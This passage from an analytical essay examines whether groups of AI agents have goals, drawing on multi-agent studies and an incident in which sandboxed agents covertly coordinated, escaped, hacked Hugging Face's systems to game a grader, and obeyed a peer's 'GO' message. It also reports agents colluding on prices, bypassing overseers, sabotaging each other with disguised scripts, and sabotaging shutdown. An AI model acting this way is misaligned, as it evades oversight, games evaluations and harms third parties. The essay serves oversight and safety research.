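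Goal-directed behaviour that appears only in the group has at least three possible explanations. The group may have a goal, in the sense that assuming it has one lets us predict what it will do when circumstances change. Its members may be so alike that they all react to a situation in the same way, which can look like a plan. Or the group may divide its work in a way that loses a constraint a single agent would have kept, as happened when the password-reset planner lost the rule about old links.

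If the group has a goal, it should find another route to its result when somebody blocks the one it uses. If its members are just similar instances, they should all respond to the block, each changing what it does as it would alone. If the group has only lost a constraint, it should behave well once every member has that constraint in its context. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same group.

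### A consultancy that left out its objectors

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the team acted as a consultancy. A client asked for a plan to make or save money, and agents with titles such as "research director" and "web search intern" discussed it by email until a "communication director" wrote the proposal. The researchers based each request on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so there was always a profitable plan that regulators had considered unlawful.

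The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the job and coders approved each other's work. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

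A language model graded each consultancy proposal for business value and for how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues call the second grade an ethics score, but they claim only that it measures whether a model follows its developer's published standard. For the software tasks, they ran the code and counted outcomes such as missed sepsis cases.

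The single agents were a fairly careful control. In the consultancy tasks, each received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal, so role names alone can't explain the difference between the single agents and the teams.

In one task reported by Shen and colleagues, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and listed its most profitable groups of customers. A single agent on Claude Opus 4.1 replied that targeting those customers would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve people's finances instead. An organisation of agents on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Its proposal included a compliance plan to minimise regulators' scrutiny. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0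 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap fell to 2.27 points. Refusals therefore accounted for about 22 per cent of the original gap, and the rest came from what the agents wrote when they accepted the job.

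An AI grader might also reward cautious wording, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, while the AI grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85. The gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller but still large. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's (a rank correlation of 0.57).

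The transcripts suggest how the organisations ended up with worse plans. Some agents, mostly those with broad roles, emailed the others about ethical problems. Agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored these emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had objected. The agent that put the proposal together therefore worked mainly from the contributions of agents who had no objections.

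In the software team, agents deferred to each other. In one run, a coder came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

The consultancy's emails would look the same whether the group silenced its critics in order to win the contract or each agent just wrote to whoever was helping it finish its own part. The business goal came from the client's request, but we still need to explain why the ethical limits disappeared. Similarity between the agents can't be the main reason, because they all ran on the same model and only some objected.

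The structural explanation fits better. A single agent has the whole request in its context and, in these tasks, almost always discussed its ethics, whereas a web-search intern has a list of things to look up. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies that differed in size, hierarchy and who could email whom, and found that these features made little difference. The damage may come from dividing the work into narrow jobs, which all of these consultancies did.

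Shen and colleagues report that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap, which is awkward for this view. If the ethical constraint had only dropped out of the agents' contexts, we might expect a reviewer to restore it. But a team that ignores objectors can also ignore a reviewer, and a team that approves without checking gains little from another approval.

### The same organisation with a newer model

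When the researchers replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 and kept the tasks the same, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Organisation's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the first two settings, the organisations' advantage on business goals shrank along with the ethics gap. In the news recommender, however, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount (0.213). Better individual agents therefore produced a better team, but the ethics gap between the team and a single agent did not shrink.

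The GPT models mostly showed no gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1's ethics scores were already low when it worked alone, so they had less room to fall in organisations. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or got the format wrong, and single agents usually did better on the business goals. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against principles from OpenAI's own Model Spec. They found differences between single agents and organisations in only some of the scenarios. They therefore claim only that some models, in some realistic tasks, keep to their developer's standard alone but depart from it in an organisation.

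These results complicate the structural explanation, because teams with much the same structure lost the constraint with one model and largely kept it with another. A team probably loses a constraint only when its division of labour leaves the constraint out and its members don't restore it. An engineer can't tell whether her team will behave worse than one agent just by knowing how it divides its work or just by testing one agent.

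### Sellers that stopped undercutting each other

In a Bertrand pricing game, a simple model of competition, sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Anthropic ran such games with three to eight agents, all facing the same wholesale price and each told to maximise its own profit.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item and charge 16, and 60 customers divide evenly between them each round. Each seller makes 120 per round. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 will get all 60 customers and make about 359 that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10 and stay there, it will make next to nothing after that. By the end of the third round, it will have made slightly less than the 360 it would have made by leaving its price alone. A seller that thinks ahead may therefore keep its price high purely for its own benefit, as long as it expects the others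 to do the same.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

A regulator could usefully describe the sellers as a cartel that wants high prices. She would then have had reason to expect little from closing the private channel, because the sellers could use the listings instead. But this doesn't show that the group had a goal its members lacked, since each seller wanted profit and high prices provided it.

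The similar-instances explanation also fits this case well. Just as copies of one model can pick the same name without discussing it, these sellers may have picked the same price. Matching prices are also weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would charge the same price under fierce competition, though it would be close to 10. To tell collusion from competition, we would want to know how far above cost the prices stayed and what the sellers did when a newcomer with lower costs undercut them.

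Anthropic's other experiments show that similar agents can coordinate to their own disadvantage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other) but both lose if both defect, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their total reward. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests, sending up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

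A group pursuing its joint interests would have done neither. So when similar agents act in step and profit from it, as the sellers did, the profit may be partly luck. We should attribute a goal to the group only after seeing its members act in step when that helps the group and stop when it doesn't.

Lost constraints explain less of the sellers' behaviour than of the consultancy's, because nobody split up the sellers' problem. Each seller had its own costs and instructions, along with the market prices, in its context from the start.

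### Agents that would each wait for permission

The sellers' incentives depended on what they expected from each other. Whether an agent lets people stop it also depends on what it expects from other agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows humans to oversee it, correct it and switch it off.

In the off-switch game, the usual mathematical model, an agent can act, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the agent doesn't know which. Acting is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average if the human always judges correctly, because she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. So an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them.

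*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether this still works with more than one agent. In the paper's terms, an agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents are off. An earlier version describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or wait for its government. The first number in each cell is system A's payoff and the second is system B's.

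| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

(If A switches itself off, it always gets 0.)

When B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A waits and counts as individually corrigible. B does too, since its situation is the same. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. If each expects the other to act, both act, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. They end up with 3 each instead of the 6 each they could have had.

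Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has even one stable outcome in which an agent prefers not to wait. In this example, it is also stable for both systems to wait, so the table shows only that they might bypass their governments.

The published paper has an example without that way out. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to lose money. If the other campaign were off, either agent would narrowly prefer asking the manager, which it values at 0.49, to launching, which it values at 0.48. But the manager sometimes makes mistakes, and an agent that asks gives her the chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The only stable outcome in which each agent settles on one option is that both launch without asking.

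Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of the agents' actions simply add up, any number of individually corrigible agents will be corrigible as a group. A small departure from addition can break this result. With the settings in the paper, an agent goes ahead without asking once it expects its action to be worth more than 0.5 on average, because the risk of the human wrongly stopping it then outweighs the benefit of her advice. An agent that expects 0.4 asks first. But if its action and a second agent's action together bring a bonus of 0.15, its own action is worth 0.55 whenever the second agent acts, and it stops asking.

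None of this involves a group goal. A single agent in charge of both countries' systems would choose to wait and collect 6 for each. Nor does it require similar agents, since different models with the same payoffs would face the same choice. The structure causes the outcome, as in the consultancy, but without any instruction getting lost between agents. Waiting becomes a worse option when the other agent may not wait, so reminding both agents to ask first would do little unless it also changed what each expected the other to do.

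This result applies to idealised agents that choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. Language models don't calculate expected values this neatly, and letting the agents talk might make the problem better or worse. The proof doesn't show how often real teams will bypass their overseers, but it does show that a group isn't necessarily safe to oversee just because every member passed the test alone.

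### The agents that called themselves a swarm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. The agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without any human telling them to, they found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared internal service, then reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

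OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

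The incident began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they carried on instead of submitting them because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

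This case shows how describing agents in terms of beliefs and goals can predict behaviour that a simpler description would miss. Someone who knew only that the agents needed a correct answer, and had one, would expect them to stop. Their false belief explains why they continued for days.

It is harder to say whether the goal belonged to the group. The agents divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some looking for passwords and others coordinating. Some stopped working on their own tasks to look for things useful to the collective, and one remarked in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". An agent running out of computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much bigger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents.

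Agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents "sacrificed their own", which is a bit strong, because some agents looked for recruits with little budget left, and one argued that its target had already spoiled its chance of a passing score and had nothing to lose. Still, we would predict these experiments badly if we assumed that each agent wanted only to pass its own test.

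The group was much less unified than the word "swarm" suggests. OpenAI writes that it was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and describes agents that blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some agents read the message board, judged that the others were acting unethically, and left. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that even the main coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

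In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased their first message board. By 8 July, agents had created another. These agents were new runs, and the one that set up the main board didn't know that others had begun a different one a few hours earlier. Many instances of one model were stuck on similar tasks in the same surroundings, and several of them had the same idea. The similar-instances explanation therefore accounts for this apparent group effort to get round an obstacle, without assuming a group that remembered its old board and wanted it back.

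OpenAI thinks the idea itself came from training. It trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

A lost constraint also contributed. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. It had kept the rule that it needed permission but had lost track of who could give it. The password-reset team's merge script has a similar weakness.

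OpenAI had also left out some constraints from the start. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the group's behaviour depended heavily on what was in each member's context, though it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

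We should be careful with the evidence here because much of it consists of the agents' own descriptions. A language model can play a swarm in a single conversation, so agents calling themselves a swarm is little evidence that they are one. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse most of it. They found that these agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and warn that this may have made the group seem more impressive and coordinated than it was. The number of messages is fairly well established, but the evidence that the group was a collective with a common purpose is weaker.

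### Worse agents or a worse swarm

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests two ways to understand the incident. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent more misaligned, meaning more inclined to act against what its developers intended. Alternatively, we can treat the swarm itself as an agent and say that it was less aligned than its members. Anderson describes the two mechanisms as overlapping. He published this in August 2026, on the same day as the two investigations, and called his claims somewhat speculative.

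The agent that obeyed the "GO" message and the speed with which others joined in both support the idea that contact made individual agents worse. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, although they realised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

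But that 90 per cent may be weaker evidence of the group's influence than it seems. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ended up on the board, and those were probably easier to persuade than the rest. To measure the group's influence, researchers could take an agent's context from just before it found the board, run one copy with the messages and another without them, and compare what the two did next.

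The case for treating the swarm as an agent rests on what its members achieved and risked together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would not have reached alone. But this could reflect the group's ability more than its goals. A thousand agents that each want to cheat will cheat more effectively if they share their discoveries, and the group's goal may still be the same as theirs. The experiments in which agents risked their own results are better evidence, because there the individual's goal conflicted with the group's.

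Anderson suspects that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than ordinary agents, partly because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. The swarm only partly supports this. Its agents mostly started communicating after they got stuck, but their goal throughout was only to pass a test.

He also discusses a case in which the goal came from outside the group of agents. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude agents for an espionage campaign and divided the work into harmless-looking pieces, so that no agent had to accept the whole plan. The agents' joint behaviour had a clear purpose, and anyone who worked it out could have predicted much of that behaviour, but the purpose was the hackers'. An overseer who finds a group-level goal should therefore check whether a person put it there before concluding that the agents came up with it.

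The two readings of the OpenAI incident lead to different precautions. If contact made each agent behave worse, developers can train agents to distrust instructions from other agents, as OpenAI is now doing. If the swarm was itself an agent that behaved worse than its members, someone also has to monitor the group as a whole, because the problem may not be visible in any single transcript. One transcript might show an agent helpfully sharing its notes, another an agent running an odd experiment, and a third an agent waiting for permission.

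## The case that giving up goal words hides dangers from overseers

An overseer who read those three transcripts one at a time could describe each accurately and still not realise that the agents were attacking another company. This is the main worry of people who think the warning against mental words goes too far. If overseers stop asking what a group of agents is trying to do, they may not notice when it is trying to do something dangerous.

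Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Some things that a group brings about keep happening after somebody replaces a member or blocks the route the group was using.
2. A description of the group's goal predicts this, and a part-by-part description that takes similar effort does not.
3. Overseers look for what their vocabulary names.
4. Missing a real goal costs more than a false alarm.

So overseers should keep phrases like "is trying to", at least for some groups. The argument could fail even if AI teams do have goals of their own, because overseers might spot those goals just as well using other words.

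### Goals that no member has

Hammond and colleagues (2025) set out the worry in a general form in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Like Dennett, they ascribe a goal only when doing so helps to predict behaviour. The goal of building a mound predicts much of what a termite colony does, though it would be odd to ascribe that goal to a single termite. They also imagine moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out posts that users dislike, but together the bots might steadily shift users' political views.

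As before, the way to tell whether that shift is a goal or a side effect is to block one way of producing it. If the network stops its bots from hiding posts and people's views stop shifting, the shift was probably a side effect. If the bots start producing the same shift by reordering posts, the network would do better to treat the group as steering its users.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that a group could come to protect itself. Agents that depend on one another to finish a job might keep each other running, although none would resist a shutdown when working alone. An engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Methods for finding goals inside one model may not work on a goal that belongs to several.

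In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among advanced AI agents, and their worry was speculative. Their closest example was a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have since provided a real, though disputed, case.

Persistence is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the researcher Andrew Critch tells stories of AI technology leading to human extinction without any single human or machine agency causing it. An announcement from Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of the processes involved, which are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". He gives wars and economies as obvious examples. When one bakery closes,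 another sells the bread. When a port closes, trade continues because individual merchants profit from finding another route. We can predict this from what the merchants want, without attributing a goal to the economy.

The first premise therefore seems true of some groups, but it doesn't establish much on its own. Testing the second means changing a team's rules and comparing predictions, as the engineer did with her password-reset team, and few real AI teams have gone through such a test.

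### Whether overseers miss what they have no word for

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) make an early version of the claim about vocabulary, arguing that people who think AI systems can't have agency will never accurately recognise when they are giving up their own agency to one. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it if it works out for itself how to reach a goal, acts without a person in between, behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and plans far ahead. The password-reset team meets the first two criteria fairly well, since the engineer tells it what she wants without saying how, and a script puts the result online without anyone's approval.

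Chan and colleagues argue that treating a system as an agent doesn't have to excuse the people who deployed it, because an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They are responding to some people's objection that calling software an agent lets its makers escape blame.

Their claim about recognition concerns people who rule out AI agency altogether. An overseer could avoid the word "goal" in her reports and still think that a team of agents might have one. Avoiding the word might make her more likely to overlook a goal, but nobody appears to have tested this on people who oversee AI systems.

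The closest evidence comes from accident investigation. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, hold that the causes investigators emphasise depend largely on their assumptions about how accidents happen. Safety researchers call this the "what you look for is what you find" principle. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight investigation manuals and the assumptions behind them. If a manual's questions are about equipment and training, investigators may write mostly about those.

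But this is evidence about assumptions and methods, and words are only one part of those. It also gives a reason to avoid goal words. Freire and colleagues note that people readily see agency and intention in very simple non-human things, given the right cues. Overseers whose form has a box for "the group's goal" may well fill it in even when the group has no goal.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether giving up goal words hides dangers from overseers. They could collect logs from forty teams of agents, half of which had shown a group-level goal when somebody changed their working conditions. One group of overseers would fill in a form about what each team is trying to achieve, a second about each agent's prompt, tools and errors, and a third about what the whole system optimises and what feedback loops it contains. The researchers would count the goals each group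 found and the false alarms it raised. If the third form worked as well as the first, overseers would have a reason to examine whole systems, but no particular reason to describe them in goal words.

### "Optimises" and "feedback"

An engineer could tell her manager that "the merge loop optimises for getting code past the checks", and he would understand that closing one route might not be enough. He would still be taking the intentional stance, only in drier language. Switching to "optimises" therefore keeps the useful part of goal talk and probably loses some unwanted suggestions about an inner life. This is a good objection to insisting on the everyday words, but whoever raises it accepts that overseers need some way to talk about goals.

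Describing a group's behavior as "feedback" leads to a different prediction. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen a change. Hammond and colleagues recount how trading programs fell into an unexpected loop of this kind in the flash crash of 2010. The loop explains how trouble could grow so quickly, but it gives us no reason to think the programs would have looked for another way to crash the market if somebody had blocked the first, and they presumably wouldn't have. A team of agents that keeps getting round a security check may look for another way when one is blocked, so an overseer who writes only "feedback" could leave out the most important part of the warning.

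People can notice some dangers of whole systems without describing them in terms of group goals. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) looks for dangers in imagined uses of AI agents in a smart electricity grid and in social welfare. It describes herding among trading agents, tacit collusion in the energy market and implicit social scoring, all without saying that a group wants something. But because the scenarios are imagined, they can't show how many real dangers an overseer would miss by avoiding goal words.

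### 2.4 million requests and no plot

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, which shows how much can go wrong without a group goal.

Each agent's goal was to get its own jobs done. Adding a group goal such as "keep the queue full" would make the predictions worse, because an overseer would then expect the agents to resist a fairer way of sharing the system. Anthropic thinks a forum where agents could agree on rules might help, depending on their prompts and how willing the model is to collaborate. An overseer who looked only for group goals would find none here and might wrongly conclude that nothing needed fixing.

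Goal words can also lead people to look for a hidden motive when the cause is a missing instruction. The team broke the old reset links because the planner left one rule out of a file. If the engineer's manager hears that the team "wanted to ship fast", he may spend a week trying to find out why it was in a hurry.

Researchers have made a similar mistake about single models. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down partway through a series of maths problems, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But according to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a later investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. A developer who believes the first explanation might retrain the model, while one who believes the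 second might start by rewriting the prompt. (Finishing the task is a goal too. The better explanation replaced an exciting goal with a dull one, and didn't do without goals.)

### What went wrong with the talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think AI safety researchers are too quick to find exciting goals in AI systems. They criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

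The apes seemed to do very well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". But the researchers mostly noted down whatever impressed them, without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace was also hopeful at first about his chimpanzee, Nim. After recording and counting Nim's signs, he realised that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, nearly all demanding an orange. Signing more or less at random until food arrived would explain a lot of this.

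Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and overblown interpretations. In one popular story, GPT-4 deceived a worker it hired on TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of a hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have just been playing badly.

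They suggest a useful control for experiments about shutdown. A model told to finish a task no matter what and also to shut itself down has contradictory instructions, so it may waver. Researchers could give it instructions that contradict each other in the same way, but about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, its wavering over shutdown is little evidence of a wish to survive. The engineer could likewise replace the security check with a slow spelling check. If her team bypasses that just as often, it probably isn't trying to avoid security in particular.

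Summerfield and colleagues also consider the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that judging evidence by how much is at stake encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that poor work damages the field's credibility. They don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and they accept that mental words can be part of a reasonable description.

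### Replies to the critique

Gupta and colleagues agree with much of this. They tested two tools meant to detect deception inside a model, and found that the tools often reacted to harmless sarcasm and to a model translating somebody else's lie. But they argue that a few worrying observations can justify monitoring and further investigation, even if they can't support a claim about what the model intends. They point out that people used demands for more evidence to delay regulating tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

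Researchers can also keep the word "scheming" and grade the anecdotes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores social media posts about scheming from 0 to 9. A claim with no transcript, screenshot or link gets only 2, and a post can't get one of the higher scores if an innocent explanation is just as plausible.

A stronger reply is to do the experiments properly. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They work at the UK AI Security Institute, as Summerfield and colleagues did, and cite the Summerfield group's critique as an influence. They registered their plan in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

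They varied twelve features of these settings independently. Six were "strategic", meaning roughly that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. Examples include a threat to replace the agent and a conflict between its goal and its employer's. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently. They then tested how much each set helped to predict when models would do something people wouldn't approve of.

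Suppose that, on some scale, the strategic features alone improve the predictions by 60, the other features alone improve them by 50, and all twelve together improve them by 100. The strategic features add 60 if we include them first and 50 (100 − 50) if we include them last. The average is 55, so their share is 55 per cent. The real share was slightly over half, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most models.

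This gives the second premise some support, at least for single models. An overseer who ignored threats and conflicting goals would have predicted these models' behaviour noticeably worse, but ignoring everything else would have hurt her predictions about as much. One result also fits the goal description poorly. Whether an action would work made little difference to whether models took it, though it should matter a lot to an agent that acts to get a result. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their prompts often signalled only subtly whether an action would work, and that they had adjusted the settings until the models misbehaved often enough to study.

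They deliberately call the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", which would suggest that it comes from the model's values. In one setting, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and recent Claude models almost always sent it unless there was a conflict of goals. In the transcripts, the models were often asking the user to clarify the request, although failing to send the email sounds like sabotage.

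### Three agents and one server

It is harder to say whether goal words help or mislead in what Anthropic calls a "turf war". Anthropic started three instances of one model on a shared machine and asked them to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in TypeScript and one in Go. At first, no instance had any information about the others.

Each agent soon found that something was interfering with its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One agent decided to give its killing script a random, innocent-looking name so the others couldn't easily find and stop it.

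An overseer who described these actions one at a time would keep being surprised, because the agents had real goals and she would have needed to know them to predict what happened next. If she thought "each agent is trying to get its own version running and keep it running", she would expect an agent that lost an account or a script to find another way.

The agents had incompatible instructions, and none of them had set out to harm the others, so they were wrong about each other's motives, at least at first. Once they had retaliated, though, each agent really was under attack, so its mistaken belief would have seemed better supported over time. An overseer who opened the log in the third hour could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the model was malicious. She might replace one of the agents, but the new one would get the same instructions and probably start fighting too. It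 would be much easier to decide which language the program should use.

Describing the three as a group with a goal wouldn't help either. Together, they weren't pursuing anything.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. This suggests that correcting agents' beliefs about each other's motives helps to end the fighting. But models that are better at working out what others want may also be more peaceful for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the agents in half the groups at the start that their colleagues had different tasks.

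Goal words were still useful after the agents stopped fighting. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". An overseer who had stopped asking what each agent wanted would have thought the contest was fair.

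### How likely a goal has to be before an overseer acts

Whether a miss costs more than a false alarm depends on what the overseer is thinking of doing. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that a team has a dangerous goal. If she acts and there is no such goal, she pays F, the cost of a false alarm. If she does nothing and there is one, she pays M, the cost of a miss. For simplicity, assume that acting on a real goal prevents the whole loss and costs nothing extra. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. She should act if

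pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

Monitoring a team more closely takes few resources, and failing to monitor a dangerous one could do great harm. If the harm from a false alarm is F = 2 and the harm from a miss is M = 100, closer monitoring is worthwhile when the probability that the team is dangerous is above 2 / 102, or about 2 per cent. The overseer needs to be surer before telling the public that the team is scheming, because a false accusation could ruin her credibility, and keeping quiet does less harm when she can go on monitoring in the meantime. With F = 60 and M = 20, she should be more than 75 per cent sure (60 / 80).

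If she thinks the probability is 10 per cent, she should monitor the team but not accuse it. Monitoring has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 10 for not monitoring. Accusing it has an expected loss of 54, compared with 2 for keeping quiet.

This largely answers the objection that high stakes bias people's judgement of evidence. The stakes affect how sure she has to be before she acts, but they shouldn't move p from 10 per cent. If she also raised p because a miss would be terrible, she would be counting the stakes twice. The fourth premise then holds for monitoring but not for public accusations, at least with numbers like these.

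The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If monitoring caught only half of the real goals, the benefit of acting would halve and the threshold would rise to 2 / 52, or nearly 4 per cent. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 teams, ten of which have a dangerous goal, and a screening tool flags nine of the ten along with 99 harmless teams. A flagged team then has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify monitoring it. But there are eleven false alarms for every real one, and overseers who get used to false alarms may start ignoring the tool.

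A very large M causes a different problem, which is that hardly any team would be safe enough to leave alone. If a miss did 2 million units of harm and a false alarm still did 2, the threshold would fall to about one in a million. An overseer with limited time would have to start with the teams where an hour of monitoring prevents the most expected harm.

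## How to use belief and goal words with care

An overseer choosing which team to look at next will rarely have read the logs, so she relies on what other people have written about each team. If an engineer writes that her agents "wanted" to skip a check, the overseer needs to know whether the engineer saw them bypass several versions of the check or just found the word convenient.

The engineer can help by making clear how much she is claiming. For example, "the team plans to release on Friday" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

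### Four strengths of claim

A statement about a group's beliefs or goals could be a component claim, which names a part that somebody built. For example, the claim could be that a file called "plan" contains a line giving Friday as the release date. Anyone can check this by opening the file. An engineer who makes this claim should withdraw it if the line isn't there, or if nothing in the system reads the file any more.

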